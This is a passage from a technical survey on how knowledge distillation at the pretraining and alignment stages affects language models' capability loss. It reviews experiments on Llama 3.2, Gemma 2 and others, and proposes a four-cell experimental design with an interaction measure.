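The first term reflects the extra exposure to noise, and the second is what the network gains from the pattern. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², more training makes the disturbed network worse.

Springer and colleagues did not test distillation, and their result could mean that it makes a model either less or more fragile. A teacher lets a student reach a given quality with fewer tokens, so a distilled model might be less fragile than an equally good one that trained for longer. But if fragility comes from learning many weak patterns, and a teacher helps the student learn them sooner, distillation would make the student more fragile at the same token count. The student used by He and colleagues had trained on 4 trillion tokens, beyond the point where Springer and colleagues found problems in an earlier 1B model from the same project, so its losses may be larger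 than those of a less heavily trained model. Llama 3.2 and the Llama-based Minitron models inherited weights from a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and may have inherited its sensitivity too.

### A weaker use of examples

Distillation can also alter the measured cost by changing how the base model responds to test conditions. *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2026), a study prompted by Llama 3.2 and Gemma, found that distilled models benefit more from extra computation at test time, such as drawing several answers. It also reports that distillation impairs in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, especially the kind that relies on induction heads. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) summarises the explanation that some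 next tokens are almost certain given the context, and a teacher's soft probabilities blur them.

If a distilled base model makes poorer use of the examples in a test prompt, its score before post-training will be too low, and the capability loss will look smaller than it is. NVIDIA's GSM8K scores could have this problem because they use five examples before post-training and none after. The effect could be small, and nobody seems to have measured it for these models, but it would bias the comparison in favor of the ones that had a pretraining teacher.

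The greater variety in a distilled model's answers might matter in reinforcement learning, which can only reward a correct answer if the model produces one. The results of He and colleagues give this idea limited support. In the first round, the undistilled model gained 16.7 points on GSM8K and the model distilled from the 7B teacher with forward KL gained 16.3, so variety brought no advantage. On the harder MATH problems, the undistilled model gained 4.6 points and the distilled model gained 9.0.

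The abilities that a teacher improves also seem to vary with the set-up. In He and colleagues' mid-training, distillation favoured reasoning over factual recall. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they compared ordinary and distilled continued pretraining. Ordinary training did better on difficult reasoning and mathematics, while distillation did better on common sense, factual retrieval and reading comprehension. They used different models and data from He and colleagues, and kept only the teacher's most probable tokens as targets. Whether distillation helps or hurts on one test, with one teacher, is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help or hurt in another model family.

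## Same base model, different alignment methods

He and colleagues kept post-training the same and varied what came before it. Measuring the effect of alignment distillation requires doing the reverse, by post-training the same base model with and without help from a larger one. Both versions then share a base score, so only their final scores need comparing.

For a fair comparison, the control should also use the same prompts, train for about as long, and not use answers from a larger model. Few published experiments meet all these conditions, and many omit the base model's score. Without that score, the two methods can still be compared with each other, but it's unclear whether either one made the model worse.

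### Distillation with little data and with a lot

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, used the released base weights of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B as students. They trained on subsets of at least 10,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open dataset of 939,000 prompts with answers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher for each subset. They gave one version of each student only supervised fine-tuning, and followed it with distillation in the other. During distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities, partly on the dataset's answers and partly on text the student generated, using a symmetric divergence related to KL.

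The table gives averages over five tests: IFEval and InFoBench (instruction following), BBH (multi-step reasoning), GPQA (very hard science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options per question).

| Training examples | 1B fine-tuned | 1B distilled | 3B fine-tuned | 3B distilled | 8B fine-tuned | 8B distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 26.9 | 29.3 | 42.6 | 44.7 |
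| 20,000 | 20.4 | 21.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| 40,000 | 23.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| 100,000 | 25.0 | 24.6 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| 200,000 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 39.6 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| 939,000 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

With up to 40,000 examples, the teacher helped every student by 0.6 to 2.4 points. (Liu and colleagues mention a gain of up to 5 points at 10,000 examples, but the averages don't show a gain that large.) With more data, the advantage nearly disappeared for the 3B and 8B models and was small and inconsistent for the 1B model.

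Some of the distilled students' early advantage may come from extra training, since they started from the fine-tuned students and so trained twice. At 10,000 examples, fine-tuning took only about 156 steps, and the fine-tuned 3B scored 0.35 on BBH, which almost certainly means it hadn't learned to answer in the expected form. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning might have fixed that as well as distillation did.

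MMLU-Pro is the most informative of the five tests for capability loss. The fine-tuned 8B scored 38.4 with 10,000 examples but only 34.7 with all 939,000, and the distilled 8B fell almost as far, from 38.7 to 35.2. The distilled 3B and 8B beat their fine-tuned counterparts on MMLU-Pro at all nine data sizes, by an average of 0.7 and 0.8 points. On BBH they did worse at every size from 40,000 examples up, by as much as 5.7 points. Distillation therefore preserved little knowledge, if any, and the distilled models were worse at reasoning, or at least at following BBH's answer format.

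Liu and colleagues also sampled five answers per prompt from the 70B teacher and trained the 8B student on them, but this did no better than fine-tuning on the original answers. MMLU-Pro stayed at 34.6, and IFEval was 5.9 points lower.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the student could learn little from the teacher because both had learned from the same data. They replaced the teacher with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had much broader post-training, and the 8B student's average rose by about 4 points even with the full dataset. They also compared the student's loss with that of a frozen copy on the same batches. The student's loss fell steadily further below the copy's with the stronger teacher, but was often higher than the copy's with the original one.

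That stronger teacher better represents the ones Google DeepMind and NVIDIA used, which had far more knowledge than the student's fine-tuning data could provide. But Llama 3.1 8B had no pretraining teacher, so the restored advantage was observed only in an ordinary base model, and it is unclear whether Llama 3.2 1B would gain as much. Tulu 3 may also include answers from larger models, as open instruction sets often do. If so, the fine-tuned students also received some alignment distillation.

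A larger model can also raise a smaller model's benchmark score by supplying practice questions. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues took the 1B model already fine-tuned on Tulu 3 and trained it on 1,100 questions from ARC-Challenge. It scored 26.7 after more fine-tuning, barely above guessing, and 38.1 after distillation. With another 100,000 questions that a 70B model had written and answered, it reached 70.2. Meta's published gain for Llama 3.2 1B on this test is 26.6 points. Practice questions written by a teacher model can produce a gain of that size, whether or not the student's other knowledge improves.

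### Soft targets without a larger model

Liu and colleagues' distilled students differed from the fine-tuned ones in several ways. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) isolated one of them, the softness of the targets. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that can see the correct answer in its prompt. It gives probabilities for each token of that answer, and the student, which sees only the question, learns to match them by forward KL. The method uses the same text as ordinary fine-tuning and no larger model.

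The comparison also includes an existing method in which the student writes its own answer and the same kind of teacher scores it. The new task in the table is tool use, which means making correct calls to software. The drop in the average score on five general tests, including MMLU and IFEval, measures the loss of general ability.

| Starting model | Cost: one-hot | Cost: soft | Cost: own text | Tool use: before | One-hot | Soft | Own text |
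|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 36.1 | 62.9 | 71.1 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 55.7 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 63.9 |

Soft targets reduced the drop in score by at most 0.8 points. The MMLU-Pro difference in Liu and colleagues' experiment is about the same size, so soft targets alone might explain it.

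Training on the student's own text saved more in three of the four models, but Llama's zero cost came with much worse tool use.

### Why a student's own text might be safer

The pushes on the logits suggest why the source of the text could matter. In fine-tuning, each token's logit moves by its target minus the student's probability. If a teacher wrote the text, the average push on token v at a given position is

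π_T(v) − π_S(v)

so the student moves toward everything the teacher does differently, including habits of wording that have nothing to do with the task. If the student wrote the text itself, the average target is just its own distribution, and the average push is zero.

Reinforcement learning breaks that balance with a reward. Let R(v) be the average reward of answers that continue with v, and R̄ the average over all continuations. The average push becomes

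π_S(v) [ R(v) − R̄ ].

Only differences that affect the reward change the student, and the probability of a token it almost never produces barely changes. Its other abilities should therefore suffer less, though they aren't fully protected, because every update changes shared weights.

On-policy distillation has only part of this protection. It trains on positions the student reaches, but with forward KL the push at each position is again π_T(v) − π_S(v), which also moves the student toward the teacher's wording. By this reasoning, it should preserve less than reinforcement learning does.

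In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) argues that states, each consisting of the prompt and the text so far, are important in post-training. The experiment is small, but it usefully starts from a base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and includes that model's scores. Nie trained the model to improve its GSM8K performance and used TruthfulQA and part of MMLU to check what it lost.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
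|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.8 | 30.0 | 43.6 |
| Mild fine-tuning | 51.2 | 29.5 | 44.4 |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 42.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| On-policy distillation from the mild model | 51.2 | 29.0 | 43.4 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive model | 46.6 | 27.5 | 43.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2 | 29.0 | 44.2 |

The student that learned from the damaged model beat it on all three tests. Nie argues that the teacher's failures depend partly on the text it has already generated, while in the student's training the teacher is used only on text the student generated. This is plausible, but the teacher's aggressive run deliberately used five passes over the data and a high learning rate, so the student may have avoided the damage because its training was gentler. Fine-tuning a fresh model on the damaged teacher's answers, with the student's training settings, would have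 settled which explanation is right.

The mild runs count against any general rule. Fine-tuning on fixed text gained 6.4 points on GSM8K and lost almost nothing elsewhere. On-policy distillation from that model matched it on GSM8K and scored slightly lower on the other two tests, by margins too small to interpret. The version that worked was not fully on-policy, because the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text. When Nie used only the teacher's probabilities for the next token, the GSM8K score fell to 4.0.

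### Separating the text from the teacher

Reinforcement learning trains on the student's own text, as on-policy distillation does, but doesn't need a larger model, so it can show how much of on-policy distillation's reputation comes from the text. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on one task at a time in three ways. They fine-tuned it on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, fine-tuned it on correct answers the student had written before training, or used reinforcement learning on answers the student wrote during training, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. One of the tasks was Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target.

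| Task trained on | Drop elsewhere: 70B's answers | Drop elsewhere: student's earlier answers | Drop elsewhere: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |

A student that had a teacher in pretraining can therefore go through further training with almost no loss and without a larger model. The fine-tuning columns are the closest to a direct test of teacher-written answers, and they show no consistent benefit from the teacher. Compared with fine-tuning on the student's own earlier answers, fine-tuning on the 70B's answers lowered IFEval by 19.3 points more, MMLU by 5.7 points less and Countdown by 1.1 points less.

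As the student changed, its earlier answers no longer matched what it would now write, which is probably why they did so little to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model during reinforcement learning, and in most cases forgetting stayed as low as before.

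Some of the large drops look more like a change in how the model responds than a loss of knowledge. After fine-tuning on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate in a chat evaluation fell from 41.6 percent to 0.0, whereas reinforcement learning left it at 42.0. A model that had only forgotten facts would still win occasionally, so the fine-tuned model may have been answering every request as though it were a number puzzle.

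Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran the complementary experiment, also on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They trained every student on the full token probabilities of a teacher, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for the task. They independently varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, whether the loss was forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, with three runs per setting.

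Forgetting depended much more on the learning rate than on who wrote the training text. Whatever the source of the text, the average score on seven unrelated tests moved by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001 and dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Forward KL reached 71 to 73 percent on the target tasks at both 0.00001 and 0.00005, so the lower rate did not hurt performance on those tasks.

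These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues. Learning rate explains part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues trained their 1B model at 0.0001, twice the rate at which Piskorz and colleagues already saw heavy losses. It can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B still lost between 27.8 and 38.5 points when fine-tuned on the 70B's answers at a rate of 0.000005.

The training signal is a more likely explanation. Piskorz and colleagues changed the text but kept the teacher's probabilities as the target, while Chen and colleagues also replaced the target with a reward. If the logit argument above is right, most of the protection came from the reward, and we shouldn't expect on-policy distillation to match reinforcement learning's results just because both use the student's text.

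A teacher might still help indirectly by allowing a lower learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the student's own earlier answers at a low rate caused less forgetting but never reached the same target score, even with more passes. With a teacher's full probabilities, a low rate was enough. This explanation remains a conjecture because neither group compared one-hot answers and teacher probabilities on the same text at matched rates. If correct, it would be a real benefit of alignment distillation.

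*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports training on text the student writes itself. In that study, models learned less and forgot more when fine-tuned on a self-teacher's successful answers than when trained on-policy with the same kind of teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the text on-policy and compared training from a teacher with training from a reward. Progress with the teacher was quick but soon levelled off or reversed, while progress with the reward was slower and lasted longer. The best results came from using the teacher only to decide which tokens of a successful answer deserve credit. This raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 46.3 to 59.0, three points above plain on-policy distillation. Those gains are on the skill being trained, so they don't measure forgetting.

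### When on-policy text does matter

Piskorz and colleagues found that reverse KL depends much more on who writes the text. Its slope for token v is

π_S(v) [ log( π_S(v) / π_T(v) ) − D ]

where D is the reverse KL at that position. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives one of them 0.001, its slope is 1.73, and if the teacher gives it one in a million, the slope is 3.45. The forward KL slopes are 0.499 and 0.500. A few positions where the teacher finds the student's favourite token absurd can therefore dominate training with reverse KL, and the choice of text determines how often they come up. On the target tasks, reverse KL scored anywhere from 35 to 72 percent.

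On-policy text had two clearer benefits. Students trained on it scored 10 to 15 points higher on a harder version of Countdown, although this advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. It also limited what else students learned from the teacher. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with reverse KL. An assistant's tone or readiness to refuse may spread in the same way, which would make this combination attractive for preserving a student's existing behaviour.

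Answers in the main experiments averaged about 94 to 135 tokens, and a student's early mistakes can compound more in longer answers. On mathematics problems with answers of around 622 tokens, on-policy text with reverse KL did best at the lower learning rate, with one run per setting. Forgetting still varied with the learning rate.

### Learning a teacher's preferences

Gao and colleagues' Advantage-Guided Distillation transfers preferences from a larger model to a student without training the student to copy the larger model outright.

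1. Fine-tune both the teacher and the student on the same 10,000 instruction examples.
2. Train a copy of the teacher with DPO on preference pairs, and keep the version from before DPO as a reference.
3. Have the fine-tuned student write an answer to each prompt in the preference data.
4. At every position in those answers, compare the probabilities that the two versions of the teacher give each possible next token.
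5. Train the student to favour tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher, with an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answers to keep it stable.

The loss for one prompt is

L_SFT − γ Σ_t Σ_v π_S(v) log [ π_DPO(v) / π_ref(v) ]

where the sums run over positions t and tokens v, and γ sets the strength of the teacher's signal. If DPO raised a token from 0.2 to 0.4 in the teacher, the token earns log 2, or 0.69. If DPO left it at 0.3, it earns nothing, however much the teacher likes it. The student thus learns what alignment changed in the teacher, and most of the teacher's other habits cancel out.

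Without the ordinary loss, though, a model would do best on this signal by putting all its probability on whichever token DPO raised the most, even an unlikely one. That may be why quality declined when Gao and colleagues set γ above 3.

They tested students of 500M, 1.8B and 7B parameters, and Llama 3.2 1B with Llama 3.1 8B as its teacher. They report only chat quality for the first three. They also ran six capability tests on Llama 3.2 1B, and its results with DPO-MIX-7K, one of the two preference datasets, were as follows.

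| Test | Before preference training | DPO | Advantage-Guided Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.0 | 40.3 | 41.8 |
| HellaSwag | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.9 | 45.2 | 48.0 |
| MMLU | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 60.5 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

The teacher clearly improved the student's chat, raising its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, from 3.29 to 3.88, compared with 3.40 for DPO. The gain in capability is much less convincing because most of it comes from TruthfulQA, where a model's score can rise even when training has damaged the model. Without that test, the average scores are 42.2 before preference training, 42.2 after DPO and 42.5 with the teacher.

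On the other preference dataset, HelpSteer2, the student trained with the teacher dropped 2.9 points on MMLU, while the one trained with DPO dropped 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers lost even more, 3.6 points, so the next-token loss may be the cause. However, a variant that started with an extra round of distillation scored 35.2 on the same data, slightly above the starting point, so the cause remains uncertain.

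Gao and colleagues also varied the source of the 1.8B student's training text and compared the resulting models on chat quality. Against the standard version, students trained on the teacher's answers won only 30.5 percent of comparisons, and those trained on the dataset's preferred answers won 30.6 percent. They attribute this to the mismatch between that text and what the student writes in use. But students trained on the dataset's rejected answers, which the student hadn't written either, won 49.1 percent, practically a tie. Perhaps mediocre text leaves more to correct using the teacher's preferences.

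### Re-aligning the released weights

Gao and colleagues' results can be compared with Martra's measurements of the same base model before and after Meta's own post-training. The two sets of results may come from different settings, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.1 | 37.7 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, then DPO | 34.4 | 45.2 | 6.6 |
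| The same fine-tuning, then Advantage-Guided Distillation | 34.7 | 48.0 | 5.3 |
| Meta's post-training | 45.6 | 43.8 | 33.9 |

Neither open recipe appears to have substantially harmed the model's performance, with or without a larger teacher at the preference stage, but neither came close to Meta's gains on MMLU and GSM8K. Distilling preferences from an 8B teacher doesn't produce those gains, so they must come from something else in Meta's recipe, such as the amount of post-training, the exam-like and mathematical data, or the larger models that probably generated part of that data.

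For Gemma 2, the evidence is mostly about preferences. *DistiLLM-2* (2025) replaced the fine-tuning stage before DPO with distillation and raised the win rate of a Gemma 2 2B student. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) evaluated Gemma 2 and Llama 3 students on three chat benchmarks and GSM8K. Post-training usually improves GSM8K scores, so they are a poor test of whether a model has forgotten facts.

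All the Llama 3.2 experiments estimate K(1, 0) − K(1, 1), the effect of alignment distillation on a base model already distilled in pretraining. In these experiments, Gao, Piskorz and Liu and their colleagues fine-tuned their alignment teachers from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the same models whose logits Llama 3.2 learned from in pretraining. Piskorz and colleagues trained their teachers separately for each task because a model may have too little left to learn from another in the same family.

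None of this shows how much the same teacher would help an ordinary 1B base model. Liu and colleagues' 8B student had no pretraining teacher, but its size could equally explain why its advantage at 939,000 examples was smaller (−0.1 points, against 0.9 for the 1B). Re-aligning Gemma 2 or Llama 3.2 can't measure K(0, 0) − K(0, 1), because no one can remove the pretraining teacher's influence from the released weights.

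## An experiment that varies both stages

The experiment requires two small base models that differ only in whether they were pretrained with a teacher. The one without a teacher is used to measure K(0, 0) and K(0, 1), and the one with a teacher is used to measure K(1, 0) and K(1, 1). Post-training each base model with and without a teacher produces four finished models and a value of K for each. He and colleagues compared base models under one post-training recipe, while the re-alignment studies of Llama 3.2 compared recipes on one distilled base model. None of these studies tested all four combinations with the same student.

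### Two savings and their overlap

Alignment distillation saves K(0, 0) − K(0, 1) on an ordinary base model and K(1, 0) − K(1, 1) on a distilled one. The interaction is the difference between those savings:

I = [ K(0, 0) − K(0, 1) ] − [ K(1, 0) − K(1, 1) ].

Calculating I from the effect of pretraining distillation gives the same value, because swapping the two middle terms leaves the sum unchanged. If I is zero, the savings from the two stages add up. If I is positive, the savings overlap, and if it is negative, each teacher helps more when the other is also used.

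Here is an example with invented costs, in points.

| | Post-training without a teacher | Post-training with a teacher | Saved by alignment distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Distilled base model | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Saved by pretraining distillation | 7 | 2 | |

Together, the two teachers save 8 points. If alignment distillation is counted first, it accounts for 6 points and pretraining distillation for 2. If pretraining distillation is counted first, it accounts for 7 and alignment distillation for 1. Both counts are correct, but they differ in where they assign the 5 points of interaction, which either teacher would have saved alone and which go to whichever stage is counted first.

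Averaging the two orders gives 3.5 points to alignment distillation and 4.5 to pretraining distillation. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, gives each teacher the points that only it saves (1 and 2, respectively) plus half of the overlap. It is a reasonable way to divide credit because it treats the teachers alike and the shares add up to 8.

The 3.5-point figure doesn't predict what happens when a developer adds a teacher, though. In this example, alignment distillation adds 6 points to an ordinary base model and 1 point to a distilled one. Splitting the overlap in half is a convention that data can't confirm. If a model already had a pretraining teacher, it would have scored 1 point lower without its alignment teacher.

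The interaction also depends on whether changes are measured in points or percentages. Suppose K(0, 0) = 12, K(1, 0) = 6, K(0, 1) = 4 and K(1, 1) = 2. Alignment distillation would lower K by 8 points on one base model and 4 on the other, an interaction of 4, but by two-thirds on both. In the main example it lowers K by 55 percent and 25 percent, so the overlap appears on either scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

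Substituting K(p, a) = B(p) − A(p, a) makes both base scores cancel:

I = [ A(0, 1) − A(0, 0) ] − [ A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) ].

The interaction and both alignment savings therefore depend only on the four final scores. A base model that handles the test format badly can distort the saving from pretraining distillation, but it can't distort the interaction or the alignment savings.

### Training the two base models

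The two base models should see the same text in the same order. If the distilled model trained on better text, the experiment couldn't separate the benefit of the text from the benefit of the teacher. Lu and Liu used the same random seed and data order for the distilled model and the one trained without a teacher.

Even when both students train on the same amount of text, distillation uses more computation because the teacher must also be run. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a teacher takes about 2 per parameter. For He and colleagues' student, with 1.48 billion parameters, a 7B teacher raises the total by a factor of about 2.6. This matters because in *MiniPLM* (2024), ordinary logit distillation at a fixed computation budget beat pretraining without a teacher only for relatively large students.

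Giving the ordinary model 2.6 times as many tokens would equalise computation but might make it more fragile, if Springer and colleagues' results on long pretraining apply. The ordinary model's larger loss would then look like evidence that the teacher had protected the distilled model. The main comparison should therefore use equal numbers of tokens, with a longer run of the ordinary model as a check.

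A third option is to match the two models' base scores, so that neither starts post-training with a higher score to lose. In He and colleagues' mid-training, the student distilled from the 7B teacher with forward KL passed the ordinary student's final reasoning average within the first 5 billion of 60 billion tokens. A model distilled in a short run could therefore match the ordinary model on reasoning before post-training, though probably not on factual recall. The short run would need its own complete learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from early in a long run hasn't settled.

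The choice of α, the teacher's share of the loss, can also bias the comparison. Lu and Liu tried six values for each teacher and reported the best for each type of test, which suits their question of what distillation can achieve. In a four-cell experiment, the same method would compare the best of six distilled models with a single ordinary model. Even if all six values were equally good, the best result would be about 1.3 standard deviations above average by chance. Researchers should fix α in advance or choose it on separate tests.

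The pretraining teacher should be a base model, because a post-trained one leaves the alignment teacher less to add and makes the interaction look too large. A high instruction-following score before post-training would be a warning sign of this. A base teacher may produce a smaller effect, but the effect would be easier to interpret, and there is some reason to expect a pattern of strengths similar to a post-trained teacher's. He and colleagues compared random tokens from mathematics or instruction data with random tokens from general text. The 7B base model was more certain about the mathematics or instruction token 82 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the post-trained version.

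Covering Llama 3.2 and Minitron requires another base model, one that starts from pruned weights and then trains with a teacher. Comparing it with a distilled model that started from random weights would show whether inherited weights change the saving from alignment distillation. Comparing it only with the ordinary model would mix the effect of the weights with that of the teacher. Fully separating the effects of weights and targets also requires pruned models trained without a teacher. The experiment would then have eight cells, and the average would cover the six orders in which the three factors can be counted.

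### Keeping larger models out of the control

Both post-training recipes should use the same prompts and about the same amount of training. Finding answers for the no-teacher recipe is harder because they can't come from a larger model. People could write them, or the student could generate them and train only on those that a program verifies. Any reward model should be no larger than the student.

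An off-the-shelf recipe may fail this requirement. *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) describes fine-tuning on a variant of the Tulu 3 dataset, followed by DPO. If larger models wrote some of the answers in that dataset, the measured saving shrinks on both base models. A small saving could then mean either that the teacher adds little or that the control also had a teacher.

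An alignment teacher the same size as the student would be a useful extra control, because it supplies soft targets without a larger model's knowledge. In Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, same-size teachers raised average accuracy by amounts ranging from 1.3 percent for a 0.7B student to 3.1 percent for an 8B student.

Using the same teacher at both stages probably increases the overlap, since the student has already learned much of what that teacher can teach by the second stage. Using an unrelated, stronger teacher at the second stage should reduce it. Llama 3.2 resembles the first case, since its alignment data probably came from its own family, and Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B resembles the second, since it changed families between stages. Running the experiment both ways would show how much the interaction depends on the choice of teacher.

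### Matching the degree of alignment

A model that changes little in post-training usually loses few points. In the example, the distilled base model loses 4 points when post-trained without a teacher and 3 with one. Suppose the model trained without a teacher wins 50 percent of chat comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the one trained with a teacher wins 45 percent. If an earlier checkpoint of the model trained without a teacher won 40 percent and had lost 2 points, linear interpolation between its checkpoints gives a loss of 3 points at a 45 percent win rate. The teacher then made no difference to the loss at that win rate, and the 1-point gap arose because the model trained with a teacher was less aligned.

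Researchers should therefore save several versions of each model, varying the training length or the penalty β, and compare costs at an alignment level that all four models reach. If a model can't reach that level, they should report the failure instead of a cost. KL divergence from the base model can't replace an alignment score, because a model can diverge far from the base without becoming more helpful or safer.

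The IFEval scores reported by He and colleagues show why each stage needs its own check. After fine-tuning, the ordinary student scored 45.8 and the four distilled students scored between 43.6 and 46.0. After DPO, the ordinary student scored 59.9 and the distilled students scored between 64.1 and 64.7.

IFEval doesn't measure alignment as a whole, however. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three students, including Gemma 2 2B, on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. This training raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from every student, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

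The comparison should match chat quality, instruction following and refusals separately. The alignment teacher shouldn't judge chat quality, because it may favour its own style. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* lists scores of all three types, which are a convenient starting point. It also states that the OLMo 2 models have had limited safety training, so a useful comparison of refusals may need extra data.

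### Repeated runs and the mark each mistake leaves

Detecting a small saving takes many runs. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently in each cell. With n runs per cell, the standard error is √(2/n) for one alignment saving and 2/√n for the interaction. With three runs per cell, the 95 percent intervals are about ±1.6 points for the saving and ±2.3 points for the interaction, which is enough to detect the interaction of 5 points but not the saving of 1 point. Detecting that saving takes about eight runs per cell. Researchers should repeat pretraining as well as post-training, because several post-training runs on one base model don't show how a second base model would behave.

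The next table applies one mistake at a time to the invented costs.

| Mistake | K(0, 0) | K(1, 0) | K(0, 1) | K(1, 1) | Alignment saving, ordinary base | Alignment saving, distilled base | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Test format hides 2 points of the distilled base model's ability | 11 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Better text, not the teacher, spares the distilled model 2 points | 11 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
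| Control data supplies half of the alignment teacher's benefit | 8 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Models with an alignment teacher stop at weaker alignment, sparing 2 points | 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Post-trained pretraining teacher delivers the alignment saving early | 11 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One unlucky run adds 2 points to K(1, 0) | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Hidden ability and better text produce the same performance losses, so only retesting the base models and checking the training data can distinguish them. Weaker alignment triples the reduction in performance loss on the distilled model but leaves the interaction unchanged, so a normal-looking interaction is not evidence that the degree of alignment matches.

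### Aligning before distilling

Cha and Cho vary the order of the two stages instead. They advise developers to align a larger model before distilling it, because they expect distillation to remove rare behaviour.

We can estimate how large the effect could be from the RLHF objective. Its ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A reward that multiplies an answer's odds by 100 raises its probability from 1 percent to about 50 percent, but from 0.1 percent to only about 9 percent. So if distillation makes a good answer ten times rarer, the same alignment leaves it much less common. The model also produces that answer less often during alignment training, so it has fewer chances to be rewarded for it.

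Their argument about DPO is less convincing. They reason that a very rare preferred answer leaves the loss almost flat, so the model stops learning. But the model is identical to its reference at the start of DPO, so the quantity inside σ is zero for every pair, and the weight on each pair's gradient is half its maximum however rare the preferred answer is. If the reference makes that answer a thousand times less likely than the rejected one, the weight at β = 0.7 falls to 0.8 percent of its maximum only once the model has made the two equally likely. Rarity is a bigger obstacle to collecting the pairs than to learning from them.

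Cha and Cho first tested the idea on points in a plane. The real distribution had eight clusters, the larger model could represent six, and the student could represent three or four. Alignment rewarded points near one chosen cluster. Across 20 runs per setting, aligning before distilling nearly always gave a higher reward and more points near that cluster, with each of three alignment methods.

In their illustration, distillation lowered the average log-probability of real points from −2.01 to −2.96, while the plausibility of the model's own points hardly changed. That drop probably overstates the effect in the experiments. To imitate a selective teacher, they raised the cluster weights to a power, which was 10 in the illustration but 1.25 in the settings listed for the experiments. Two clusters weighted 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1 with a power of 10, but only 2.4 to 1 with a power of 1.25.

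The language-model test used SmolLM2:

1. A 1.7B model stood in for the real world and wrote 10 million passages, each starting from the prompt "The".
2. A 360M model trained on those passages.
3. The 360M model wrote passages at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours likely tokens, and a 135M student trained on them.
4. Another 135M model trained on more selective passages from the 360M, written at a temperature of 0.8. The reward was based on how likely this model found a piece of text.
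5. In one pipeline, Cha and Cho aligned the 135M student directly. In the other, they aligned the 360M model and then distilled it into a 135M student.

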